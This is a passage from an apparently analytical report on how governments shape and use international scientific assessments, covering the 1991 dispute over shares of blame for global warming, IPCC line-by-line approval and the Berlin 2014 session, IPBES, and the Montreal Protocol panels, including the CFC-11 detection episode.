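A dispute over which countries were to blame for global warming began before the treaty negotiators first met in February 1991. The World Resources Institute, a respected research organisation in Washington, had estimated every country's contribution in *World Resources 1990–91* and concluded that responsibility was spread widely. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi rejected the figures and accused the institute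 of environmental colonialism.

The argument depended on how to credit countries for the greenhouse gases that nature absorbs. Oceans, soils and forests take up a large part of what people emit, and the rest builds up in the air, so a country's calculated contribution to the build-up varies with the share of absorption credited to it. The institute credited countries in proportion to their emissions, while Agarwal and Narain did so in proportion to population because they held that everyone has an equal claim to the atmosphere.

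The same measurements can give a country very different shares of responsibility, depending on how the credit for the carbon dioxide that nature absorbs is divided. As a simplified example, suppose the world emits 100 units of carbon dioxide and nature absorbs 50. A rich country with a tenth of the world's people emits 40 units, and all other countries together emit 60. If the credit is divided by emissions, the rich country subtracts 20 units and the others subtract 30. The rich country is then responsible for 20 of the 50 units left in the air, or 40%, the same as its share of emissions. If the credit is divided by population, the rich country subtracts only 5 units and the others subtract 45, so the rich country is responsible for 35 of the 50 units, or 70%.

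The published figures moved in the same direction. Jodha (1992), in *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, compared them.

| Share of net emissions | World Resources Institute | Agarwal and Narain |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17% | 27.4% |
| China | 6.4% | 0.57% |
| All developed countries | 52.6% | 67% |

Agarwal and Narain also argued that the institute had used outdated or single-year deforestation figures where it should have used annual averages. Their corrections raised the developed countries' share again, from 67% to 78.5%. The change in the rule had added about 14 percentage points, and the change in the data added another 11 or 12. A good part of their complaint was therefore about the quality of the institute's work.

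The critics' own method had weaknesses. The geographer Harold Brookfield, who commented on the dispute alongside Jodha, agreed that rich countries should bear most of the burden. But he called it a basic flaw to divide natural absorption by population, because the two have no physical connection. Under such a rule, countries with fast-growing populations would also gain larger allowances over time. Daniel Thery, who also commented, favoured equal rights for all people but found a technical fault in the institute's index that made it unusable for years when atmospheric methane fell.

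Neither rule is a scientific finding, though the institute's may have looked like one. Crediting countries in proportion to their emissions seems neutral because it leaves each country's share unchanged, but it also gives the largest polluters the largest part of a natural service. Analysts in Washington chose this rule, and no developing-country government had a say. An Indian official who read the figures had reason to discount them, as the last section described, because they came from the country that gained most from the rule. Jodha also raised a practical complaint, that researchers in the South could not take part effectively in such debates while they lacked the data and methods available to analysts in the North.

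The climate panel later supplied emissions figures that governments would use. With the OECD, it developed standard methods for national inventories, which the treaty negotiators accepted as the basis for developed countries' reports. The methods cover only how a country counts its own emissions, so governments could adopt them without settling who is entitled to the carbon that the oceans absorb, the question that had divided Delhi and Washington.

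Disputed values still entered the panel's reports despite its universal membership. One chapter of the second assessment valued a human life at $1.5 million in the OECD countries and $150,000 in the developing countries. In July 1995 the governments declined to approve the working group's report, the first time this had happened. Governments that objected to the chapter could hold up the report itself, whereas Agarwal and Narain had only been able to publish a rebuttal of the institute's figures.

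### The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment

Biodiversity had no counterpart to the climate panel in the 1990s. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had failed to interest its intended readers, and the organisers of its successor, the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, gave those readers a role from the start. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for the new assessment in 2000. It ran from 2001 to 2005, cost more than $20 million and involved about 1,360 experts from 95 countries.

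The assessment's board included representatives of four environmental conventions, UN agencies, scientific organisations, businesses and civil society. Governments could state their needs through the conventions and comment on drafts, but they did not run the assessment or approve its summaries. It had broad participation and an unusually wide range of experts, but lacked universal state membership.

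The experts examined 24 benefits that people get from nature, such as fresh water, fisheries and pollination, and found that people were degrading 15 of them or using them unsustainably. In 2006, independent evaluators working for the UN Environment Programme thought highly of the assessment's science but found little evidence that the assessment had directly affected policy, especially in developing countries.

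That verdict came only a year after publication, before some of the effects had appeared. The assessment made "ecosystem services" a standard term among officials, and the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity included the idea in the targets they adopted in 2010. In Britain, a parliamentary committee called for a national assessment on the same model, and the government commissioned one, which ran from 2009 to 2011. Still, no government had bound itself to the original assessment's findings.

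### IPBES and the 2022 framework

France proposed a permanent body on biodiversity in January 2005, shortly before the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment published its main results. Governments and scientists then spent seven years discussing whether they needed one and what it should do. Developing countries insisted that it should write reports and also help them build their own expertise. In April 2012, 94 governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in Panama City.

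IPBES resembles the climate panel, but Pouget and colleagues consider it more flexible. Its member states help decide the scope and outline of each assessment before the experts start. Its working groups form and dissolve as the subjects change, whereas the climate panel has three permanent ones. IPBES also draws on a wider range of sources, including the knowledge of indigenous peoples and local communities, who often know places that scientists have barely studied.

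The first global assessment by the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) appeared in May 2019. About 145 experts from 50 countries wrote it over three years, with contributions from another 310. The platform's member states, then 132, approved the summary in Paris. The main finding was that about a million species of animals and plants faced extinction, many within decades. The experts also found that the world would miss most of the biodiversity targets set in 2010.

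In December 2022 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which has 23 targets for 2030. The text cites the global assessment and repeats its figure of a million species in describing the problem. Most of the convention's 196 parties belonged to the platform that had approved the figure, so they had little basis for disputing it.

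The assessment had less influence on the framework's best-known target, to conserve 30% of the world's land and sea. IPBES does not recommend policies. The 30% figure came from conservation scientists and campaigners, and a coalition of more than 100 governments had taken it up. The assessment also could not settle who would pay. At the final session, the delegate of the Democratic Republic of the Congo objected to the funding arrangements, but the Chinese chair declared the framework adopted anyway.

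### Other explanations

In both cases governments made more use of findings after they had taken over the assessment, but their participation may not have been the cause. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases differed from the IPCC in budget, mandate and audience as well as membership, and a better-funded group with a duty to report to governments might have had more influence. Funding is a weaker explanation for biodiversity, because the expert assessment had ample money and roughly nine times as many experts as the IPBES assessment had main authors.

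Timing probably explains more. The Villach scientists reported when no climate negotiation was under way. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment appeared in 2005, after governments had set their biodiversity goals for 2010. The IPBES assessment came out a year before the next set of targets expired, just as negotiators needed a description of the problem for the new ones. The platform's members had ordered the assessment with that deadline in mind. Intergovernmental bodies are slow, but their member governments know the negotiating calendar and can request a report to fit it.

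A less flattering explanation is that governments created the IPCC to "reassert governmental control" over the science, a view included in a bibliography of climate governance research from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. The American wish to buy time fits this view better than the outcome does. The officials who hoped for delay got about three years. Then a scientific report, in Hecht and Tirpak's account, triggered the treaty process they had wanted to put off. The United States had asked for the assessment and approved its summary, so it could no longer object, as the Department of Energy had in 1986, that government officials had played no part in it.

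Participation may also have worked by teaching officials, which has little to do with fairness. Ripert's explanation was that they learned about climate change by sitting on the panel. If so, governments came to the treaty talks partly because their own staff had spent time on the subject, and a panel that leaves officials out would need another way to teach them.

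## Line-by-line approval in the climate panel

Governments influence an IPCC report from its outline onwards, so the line-by-line session comes after years of smaller decisions. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck traces these decisions using earlier research, participants' accounts and first-hand observation of the panel's meetings between 2014 and 2022.

Member states first decide whether they want a report and by when. A scoping meeting of government representatives, observer organisations and academics then drafts an outline, with chapter titles and a few bullet points under each, and the member states approve it. Countries can dispute even the outline's wording. Oil-producing countries, for example, have sometimes opposed the words "fossil fuel". The approved outline still leaves authors a lot of freedom in how they treat each topic.

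Governments and observer organisations nominate the authors. The bureau, a group of climate experts whom the member states elect for the whole cycle, chooses among the nominees. It looks for expertise and for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025). More than 800 authors and review editors from 85 countries worked on the fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014.

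The authors draft the chapters on their own. The drafts then go through three reviews, first by experts, then by experts and governments together, and finally by governments alone. Review editors must ensure that the authors consider every substantive comment and that genuine controversies appear in the text, according to a guide for scientists from the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies.

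At the end, governments approve the summary line by line but "accept" the long report behind it without going through each line. According to an IPCC factsheet (2018), acceptance means that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. Apart from minor editing, the authors may then change the chapters only to keep them consistent with the approved summary, and they must list those changes in writing.

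| Stage | What governments can do | What the authors control |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | Change and approve it | How to treat each topic |
| Selection | Nominate experts and elect the bureau | Nothing |
| Drafts | Comment in the second and third reviews | The text, after considering all comments |
| Summary | Question, block or delete any sentence | New wording, which must match the chapters |
| Full report | Accept it as a whole | The content of the chapters |

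The fifth assessment took more than six and a half years, from April 2008, when governments commissioned it, to November 2014, when they approved the last summary. They took up the chapter outlines in October 2009 and approved the first summary in September 2013. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) gives most of these dates in its history of the panel. Each approval session takes about a week, so the sessions account for very little of that time. A panel that dropped line-by-line approval but kept three rounds of review would still be slow.

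### Inside the approval session

Few other international bodies give member states so much control over a text, and the UN AI panel has no comparable procedure. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing the authors, who sit on a podium. The chair opens one sentence or figure at a time, and it is approved if nobody asks to speak. If somebody objects, the authors defend the sentence or offer another wording. If only a few delegations still object, the chair can send them to a "huddle", an informal talk at the back of the room. If many do, the chair sets up a contact group, a formal side meeting that is led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country and can last for days.

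Sometimes neither kind of meeting works. If only a few governments still object, the panel can record their dissent in a footnote or in the minutes. Delegates usually prefer the minutes, because they do not want the summary to name their country. If the opposition is wider, governments can agree to delete the sentence.

The authors have no vote, but the panel can hardly adopt a change they reject without drawing severe criticism. They can also threaten to leave. The philosopher John Broome, a lead author, recalled that governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis report, which combined the findings of the three working groups. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two camps agreed the next day.

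Preparation also helps authors. In September 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a finding that became known as the carbon budget. Warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so any limit on warming implies a limit on total emissions. Critics complained that a figure showing this relationship ignored gases other than carbon dioxide. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea entered the panel's reports, found that review comments and rumours had alerted the authors to the opposition, and they prepared their text accordingly. Governments approved the finding, which by several accounts was the last part of that summary to pass.

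Governments can therefore remove a true sentence much more easily than they can insert a false one. Readers have good reason to believe what an approved summary contains, but much less reason to think it is complete.

### Measuring the changes

Most claims about approval rest on participants' anecdotes. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) instead compares the drafts governments received with the texts they approved, for all eight summaries of the fourth and fifth assessments. Every summary grew, by 17% to 53%. In the fifth assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 words to 10,518.

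Researchers also classified every change to the 2014 summary on climate impacts by its purpose. The summary underwent 598 changes before the approval session, in response to written comments, and another 288 during it. Those 288 were about a third of the total but accounted for 46% of the added length.

| Purpose of the change | Share of changes before the session | Share of changes during the session |
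|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| More complete examples and concepts | 8% | 15% |
| Relevance to policy | 6% | 15% |

Four of the eight summaries became easier to read during approval, according to a standard score based on word and sentence length. Approval therefore did not reliably make them harder to read, contrary to what some critics had claimed. On several other measures, the summaries were about as readable as professionally edited climate reports from the World Bank and the US government. Their most consistent weakness was abstract wording and jargon, though in five of the eight the wording became more concrete between draft and approval.

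Politically sensitive passages usually grew during approval. A passage on the apparent slowdown in warming after 1998 went from 54 words to 128, and one on global economic damage went from 113 to 259. Text shrank when governments could not agree. A section on international cooperation fell from 677 words to 233, and a box on the climate convention's aim of avoiding dangerous climate change was dropped from the synthesis report. A similar box in the impacts summary was discussed at length, but it stayed in and grew by a third. Mach and colleagues attribute this partly to how the scientists in charge ran the session.

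The word counts are reliable, but assigning purposes is a matter of judgement. One member of the research team, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the working group that produced the impacts summary, so the team was partly classifying its own work. A longer passage may also be weaker if the extra words are qualifications. The comparison starts with the draft that governments received, and the authors may already have left something out of it. De Pryck reports that they use earlier government comments to identify "red lines", and that this can lead them to censor themselves.

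### Berlin, April 2014

The Bulletin's reporters followed the session on the mitigation summary, which drew representatives of 107 of the panel's 195 member governments. Their record shows that bargaining can make some sentences vaguer and others more precise.

The draft stated that greenhouse gas emissions had risen faster between 2000 and 2010 than in any of the previous three decades. China and Canada questioned its accuracy, while Saudi Arabia and India wanted it to cover a longer period. The agreed version states that emissions "continued to increase" from 1970 to 2010, with larger increases per decade towards the end of that period. This wording still includes the acceleration but makes it easier to miss.

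Another draft sentence attributed about 75% of the recent growth to energy supply and industry. Saudi Arabia objected to the focus on these two sectors. In response, the delegates held informal talks and agreed on a more informative sentence that gave separate shares for energy supply (47%), industry (30%), transport (11%) and buildings (3%).

The worst dispute was over how to group countries. The authors wanted to show emissions for the World Bank's four income groups, arguing that income explained a country's emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. The data showed that the most industrialised countries had contributed the most since the industrial revolution, but that their emissions had begun to level off in the last decade while those of upper-middle-income countries grew rapidly.

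*Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) reports that David Victor, one of the authors, named Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia among the countries that objected. Opponents of the grouping expected negotiators to take the graphs straight into the talks on a new climate treaty, due the following year. They also argued on technical grounds that sorting countries by their income at a single date biases the result. If that date falls at the end of the period, a country that industrialised quickly will be in a higher income group than it started in, and its rapid growth in emissions will be counted there. That group's emissions will then seem to have soared partly because the sorting put fast-growing countries in it.

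The authors replied that the alternatives were worse. A split between developed and developing countries, for example, would have hidden how little the poorest countries emit. Some countries proposed a footnote stating that the groups had no meaning outside the report, but others rejected it as insufficient. On the last day the authors offered a version that kept nearly the same groups but almost never used the word "income", and some countries opposed that too. After three days without agreement, the co-chair Ottmar Edenhofer proposed deleting the disputed figures, and the governments agreed. They also removed a figure that grouped countries by region. By Mach and colleagues' count, the summary lost three whole figures and ten panels.

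The section on international cooperation fared no better. Within days, Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had co-led the underlying chapter, published a complaint titled *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). He wrote that governments would approve the section only without any text that made even one of them uncomfortable, which meant deleting almost 75% of it. Mach and colleagues later measured a similar cut of 66%.

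*IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, from Edenhofer's research institute in Potsdam (PIK), points out that deleting material from the summary does not affect the technical summary or the chapters. In July 2014 the journal *Science* printed one of the deleted charts. Negotiators could still use the data, but they could not claim that every government had approved the presentation.

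The chart accompanied three articles in *Science* by some of the report's authors, who disagreed about what had gone wrong. Victor and two colleagues complained that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed on after years of work. Victor saw no way to fix this in a body that needs consensus, and suggested looking more to national assessments on such subjects. Navroz Dubash and two other lead authors thought approval was worth keeping. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* (Pidcock, 2014) quotes their reason, which was that approval sets the panel apart from "any number of technical reports". The three lead authors wanted scientists and officials to discuss politically charged data earlier. Edenhofer and a co-author defended the approved summary as scientifically credible because the authors had kept it consistent with the chapters.

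Dubash's group was right that this was more than interference with a scientific result. The emissions data were not in doubt, but somebody had to choose how to group the countries, and the choice affected which ones looked responsible, as it had in the quarrel between Delhi and Washington in 1991. Victor had the better argument about the remedy. Experts and governments had sent more than 38,000 comments on the report, and almost none gave any sign of the coming dispute. Governments could have raised the problem early but did not, perhaps because they saw no reason to reveal their position before the final week.

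### Whether approval commits governments

Supporters of approval argue that it stops governments from disowning the science later. Rajendra Pachauri, then the panel's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". Critics reply that approval weakens the text and produces a summary by policymakers rather than for them.

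Both can be true, and the Berlin session suggests that they are connected. The full report was going to include the graphs either way, so governments probably would not have spent three days fighting over whether to repeat them in the summary unless they expected approval to hurt their position in the treaty talks. Governments have more reason to weaken or delete a sentence when it would bind them more.

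How firmly a government is committed also depends on what it agreed to. In *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making*, De Pryck (2021) studied the summary of the 2014 synthesis report, which about 450 participants met in Copenhagen to finalise that autumn. De Pryck found that the consensus was made up of compromises from different stages of the assessment. Governments and authors each wanted their own perspective in the text, and they agreed on the document as a whole rather than on its individual statements. As with vote trading, a government's approval is therefore weak evidence that it believes any particular sentence.

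The clearest test of the commitment came with the special report on global warming of 1.5°C, which the Paris climate conference had requested in 2015 and governments approved in October 2018. The United States, under President Trump, asked the panel to record in the minutes that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings. That December, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a text "welcoming" the report. According to De Pryck, they worried that others would use it to call for more stringent action. The conference ended up welcoming the report's "timely completion".

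Approval did not secure the four governments' support for the report, since they resisted its political use within two months. However, they were disputing a verb rather than any finding about the climate. This fits a more modest claim, that approval makes it awkward for governments to deny a finding but leaves them free to reject what others want to do about it. The episode cannot prove that claim, because nobody knows how the four would have treated a report they had never approved. Approval may matter more in climate lawsuits, where campaigners have begun to use the summaries as evidence.

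### The timetable of the seventh assessment

Member governments can time a report to suit a negotiation, as they did with the IPBES assessment of 2019, or to miss it. Since 2024 the climate panel has been unable to agree on when to publish the three main volumes of its seventh assessment, although the authors are already writing them.

The dispute is about the second "global stocktake", in which the parties to the Paris Agreement will review their collective progress. It is due to conclude at the climate conference in late 2028 and is meant to guide later decisions on emissions targets and finance. One group of countries wants all three volumes out by then. The other group, whose most vocal members include India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, wants the volumes on impacts and mitigation to appear afterwards, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa.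 That meeting was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable, but it produced four options, which Bomzan (2026) lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

| Option | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
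| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Bomzan, writing for Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours developing countries' interests, sets out the case for a slower schedule. The bureau chose the authors only in August 2025, and the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so they have less than three years. Those who want more time also object to "politicising" the science by tying it to the stocktake. On the other side, a climate envoy from a Pacific island state called it a "travesty" that a handful of countries kept delaying reports that could help save lives.

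Neither side can have everything it wants. Under all four options, only the volume on climate science would be ready before the technical phase ends. The main question is whether ministers will have the impacts and mitigation volumes when they meet at the end of 2028. Those volumes cover the subjects on which governments have the most to lose.

In Addis Ababa the governments also failed to agree on a budget for the rest of the cycle, and scientists working on the reports warned about both problems in an open letter (Berwyn, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*, 2026). A resumed online session ended early on 4 December 2026 with a budget for 2027 but put off a decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed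 session describes the budget as only partial. The panel announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on climate science, called the announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would go on under very difficult conditions.

The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had warned in April that all the volumes could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the timetable before the end of 2026. If Skea was right, the countries that wanted later reports have now got their way without persuading anybody, because the panel cannot set a date unless everyone agrees to it.

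### The American withdrawal

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States, which had first proposed a panel of governments, to withdraw from the IPCC and dozens of other international organisations. Without a delegation at the approval sessions, the United States can no longer question or block sentences in the seventh assessment. Because it will not have approved any of them, it can also distance itself from the findings without having a note put in the minutes.

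American scientists can still write for the panel, because authors serve as individuals and bodies other than governments can nominate them. The US Academic Alliance for the IPCC is a network of universities and colleges, including Princeton and Yale, whose members have observer status and can nominate experts directly. The American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, hosts the alliance, which is handling nominations for the seventh assessment, according to AGU's *Call for Experts for Upcoming IPCC Work*. The panel can thus keep much of its American expertise, but it has more trouble replacing the approval of a government that doubts its findings. By Thompson's reasoning about endorsements, outsiders learn most from that kind of approval.

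## Ozone: small technical panels inside a universal treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet sunlight. According to the World Meteorological Organization bulletin *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, every country has ratified it, which is rare for a treaty. The parties get their scientific and technical advice from panels of individual experts, and no government approves the panels' text. This arrangement has lasted for decades, which suggests that nearly all states will use a finding without the line-by-line government approval that the climate panel requires.

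### From competing assessments to a joint one

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are stable gases, in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases would drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone.

Over the next decade, American, British and European institutions each published their own assessments of this idea. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) describes how little these reports helped the negotiations. Forecasts of the eventual ozone loss varied widely, and a government could cite whichever report suited it. The US National Academy of Sciences alone lowered its forecast from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984.

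Governments also defended what they had already done. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had restricted CFC sprays and wanted everyone else to do the same. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its producers little because they had capacity to spare. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts.

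Meanwhile Robert Watson of NASA was organising a single assessment to replace the competing ones. About 150 scientists from 11 countries wrote it. American agencies sponsored it together with the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme, the European Commission and the German research ministry. It came out in 1986 in three volumes and is one of the "blue books" that negotiators accepted. One finding was that the amounts of the two main CFCs in the air had nearly doubled in ten years.

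Parson gives the joint assessment some of the credit for ending the deadlock. Much of the science in it was already known, but American and European sponsors now backed the same text, so neither side could counter it with its own report. In 1987 the delegates argued mainly about the size and timing of the cuts. That September they agreed to halve the production and use of five CFCs by 1999.

They did this before anyone had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, which British scientists had reported in May 1985, and they deliberately left the hole out of the talks. Besides the assessment, developments in the United States also helped. American manufacturers dropped their opposition to international limits in 1986, and members of Congress were threatening trade restrictions against countries that did not act.

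### The three panels

The Protocol requires its parties to review their controls at least every four years, based on expert advice. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the atmosphere. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers the effects of extra ultraviolet light on people, plants and materials. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel works out which substitutes exist and what they cost.

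The science panel's main product is an assessment every four years. The 2022 edition projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the 2026 edition is out, and the full report will follow at the end of the year, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency. The new edition also covers the effects on ozone of stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper air. Two of the panel's four co-chairs work for American agencies, one for a British university and one for the University of Rwanda.

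The author teams for this edition assembled in early 2025, so the writing has taken just under two years. Outside reviewers commented on the drafts twice, and the scientists met in Geneva in July 2026 to settle the summary. NOAA's timetable lists no government approval step. The climate panel takes far longer, probably more because its subject is broader than because it needs government approval.

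Governments have more control over who sits on the technology panel. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* set its size at 18 to 22 members, about half of them from developing countries. Governments nominate the members, and the Meeting of the Parties, where every party has a seat, appoints them for up to four years at a time. The panel has technical committees under it, each with about 20 experts, on subjects such as foams and medical uses. The committees' co-chairs choose these experts in consultation with the panel and the experts' governments.

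Members serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments or companies. They cannot be current representatives of a party to the treaty. They meet without observers, keep their drafts confidential and work by consensus, but their reports must reflect minority views. The panel makes only agreed factual and editorial corrections to its committees' final reports before passing them to the parties, though it may attach comments. Members may not recommend policy or judge how well a country's national plan is working, so they avoid the subject most likely to offend a government.

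### Engineers from the regulated companies

Many of the technical experts work for companies that make or use the chemicals under discussion. One example is Takeshi Eriguchi, who co-chairs the committee on medical uses and chemicals. He declares on the Ozone Secretariat's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members* page that he is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese company that makes several of the regulated gases and their substitutes.

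The parties wanted engineers from industry on the panels because few others know whether a substitute will work in a factory. In 1989 the first technology panel concluded that countries could cut the five CFCs by at least 95% by 2000, far more than the treaty then required. The next year the parties agreed to phase them out completely by that date. Parson argues that engineers contributed honestly partly because their employers gained from it. A company that had to stop using CFCs learned from the committee how others were solving the same problem. Firms that used CFCs also had different interests from firms that sold them, so an expert who exaggerated the difficulty of a substitute would often be serving with someone who knew the claim was wrong.

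In November 2012 the parties adopted rules on conflicts of interest. Every year, panel members must declare their jobs, shares, patents, research grants and advice to governments, and they must report any material change within 30 days. They must also disclose who pays for their work on the panel. Such interests also arise outside industry. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP members* page shows that Marta Pizano, a co-chair of the panel, declared frequent consulting work for the agencies that carry out projects under the treaty.

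The rules define a conflict of interest as a current interest that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs a member's objectivity or gives somebody an unfair advantage. Declaring an interest or holding a strong opinion does not disqualify a member. A member with a conflict may be barred from deciding on a topic but allowed to discuss it, or barred from both. Colleagues may still question a member who is barred from both. Members who keep an interest secret for commercial reasons must say so and stay out of related discussions.

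The experts mostly handle enforcement themselves. If consultation fails, the other members can exclude a panel member from a topic only by a three-quarters majority. Diplomats can advise on a dispute but cannot vote on it. The system therefore depends heavily on experts being willing to act against their colleagues, and a group from the same industry might be unwilling.

### How the parties get answers within a year

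The panels' assessments come every four years and are often out of date when the parties make decisions, so the parties also put specific questions to the panels at their annual meetings. The technology panel can set up a task force for one question, normally for no more than a year. In October 2023, for example, the parties asked about managing refrigerants over their whole life, from filling a cooling system to disposing of the gas. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2024) published its answer the following May.

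The parties can also question the panel's answers before using them. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes how the panel presented its first estimate of how much money developing countries would need from the treaty's fund in 2027–2029. Delegates met daily that week to agree on follow-up questions. The experts also gave them a new calculation tool that showed how the model worked, and had revised figures ready for the November meeting.

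This exchange gives governments some of what they get from approval in the climate panel. They can have the experts examine a case they care about or test an assumption they distrust, but they cannot delete the experts' answer.

### The CFC-11 episode

In May 2018 researchers reported that someone was apparently breaking the treaty. CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to make foam, still supplied a quarter of the chlorine reaching the stratosphere. Countries had agreed to end CFC production by 2010 and had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006.

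CFC-11 lasts about 57.5 years in the atmosphere on average, so without emissions its concentration would fall by about 1.7% a year. From 2002 to 2012 it fell by only 0.85% a year, because leaks from old foam and equipment replaced about half of what sunlight destroyed. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) showed that the decline slowed to about 0.4% a year by 2015–2017, when it should have sped up as the old stock ran down. They calculated that emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000.

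The decline could also have slowed because the stratosphere was destroying less CFC-11. Montzka and colleagues simulated this and concluded that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which happened in their simulations only when emissions rose. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air with higher levels of other industrial gases from eastern Asia also contained more CFC-11, a pattern not seen before 2012.

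The remaining possibility was that old foam was leaking faster. The leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years to explain the figures. If demolished buildings were the source, emissions should also have risen first in rich countries, but American emissions had fallen. Montzka and colleagues therefore concluded that one or more factories were making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

At their meeting in November 2018, the parties asked the science and technology panels to report on the emissions, with first results due by the following summer. Meanwhile, other researchers narrowed down the source using measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where concentrations spike when the wind carries polluted air from the mainland. They used weather models to trace where the air in each spike had been. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*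 (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

This is a little over half of the global rise of 13,000 tonnes. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* gives the region's share as 40–60% or more. The agency, a campaign group, had already investigated Chinese foam makers in 2018 and reported widespread illegal use of CFC-11. Air measurements alone could not show which industry was responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, but by May 2019 the Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal plants.

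Global emissions fell to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, roughly their level before the rise, and emissions from eastern China also returned to about their earlier level. The timing of the fall makes Chinese enforcement the most likely explanation, although nobody can prove that the exposure caused it.

CFC-11 emissions rose for about five years before anyone published evidence of the increase. Researchers took one more year to find the main source, and emissions were back to normal within two years of the first publication. Independent monitoring networks detected the problem, and the panels then gave governments a common account of what the measurements meant. The Chinese government had less reason to discount these findings than a forecast from foreign advisers, since anyone with the right instruments could check whether there was too much CFC-11 in the air.

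### A finding without a remedy

Measurements have not always been enough. HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22, does not harm ozone but is one of the most powerful greenhouse gases the treaty controls. Reported emissions dropped steeply around 2014, but the emissions scientists inferred from the atmosphere did not. The parties asked about the gap in 2023, and the panels reported on it in 2024. According to NRDC, an American environmental group, recent studies suggest that eastern and northern China could account for 20–50% of the gap.

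IISD, a Canadian research institute, reported that the subject was among the most contentious at the parties' meeting in November 2025. A year later in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties encouraged countries to share emissions data voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis. They could not agree on setting up more monitoring stations in regions that have few, mostly in the global South. The Ozone Secretariat reported disputes over money, data-sharing and liability at the meeting.

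Emissions of both CFC-11 and HFC-23 can be measured, and much of the evidence for both points to the same part of the world. But the CFC-11 came from illegal plants, so the Chinese government could close them without giving up anything it had defended. HFC-23 comes from legal plants in a large industry, and their operators have to keep paying to destroy a gas they cannot sell. This may be why agreement on the measurements has led to so little action on HFC-23.

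Another gap concerns feedstocks, which are chemicals that factories use up in making other products. The treaty exempts them because governments assumed that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) report that production has grown and that the typical leakage is 3.6%. They calculate that if leakage continues at that rate, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes could recover about seven years later than expected. The people best placed to know how much a plant leaks usually work for its owner, so expert advice from industry on leakage needs an outside check.

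### Why governments accept advice they have not approved

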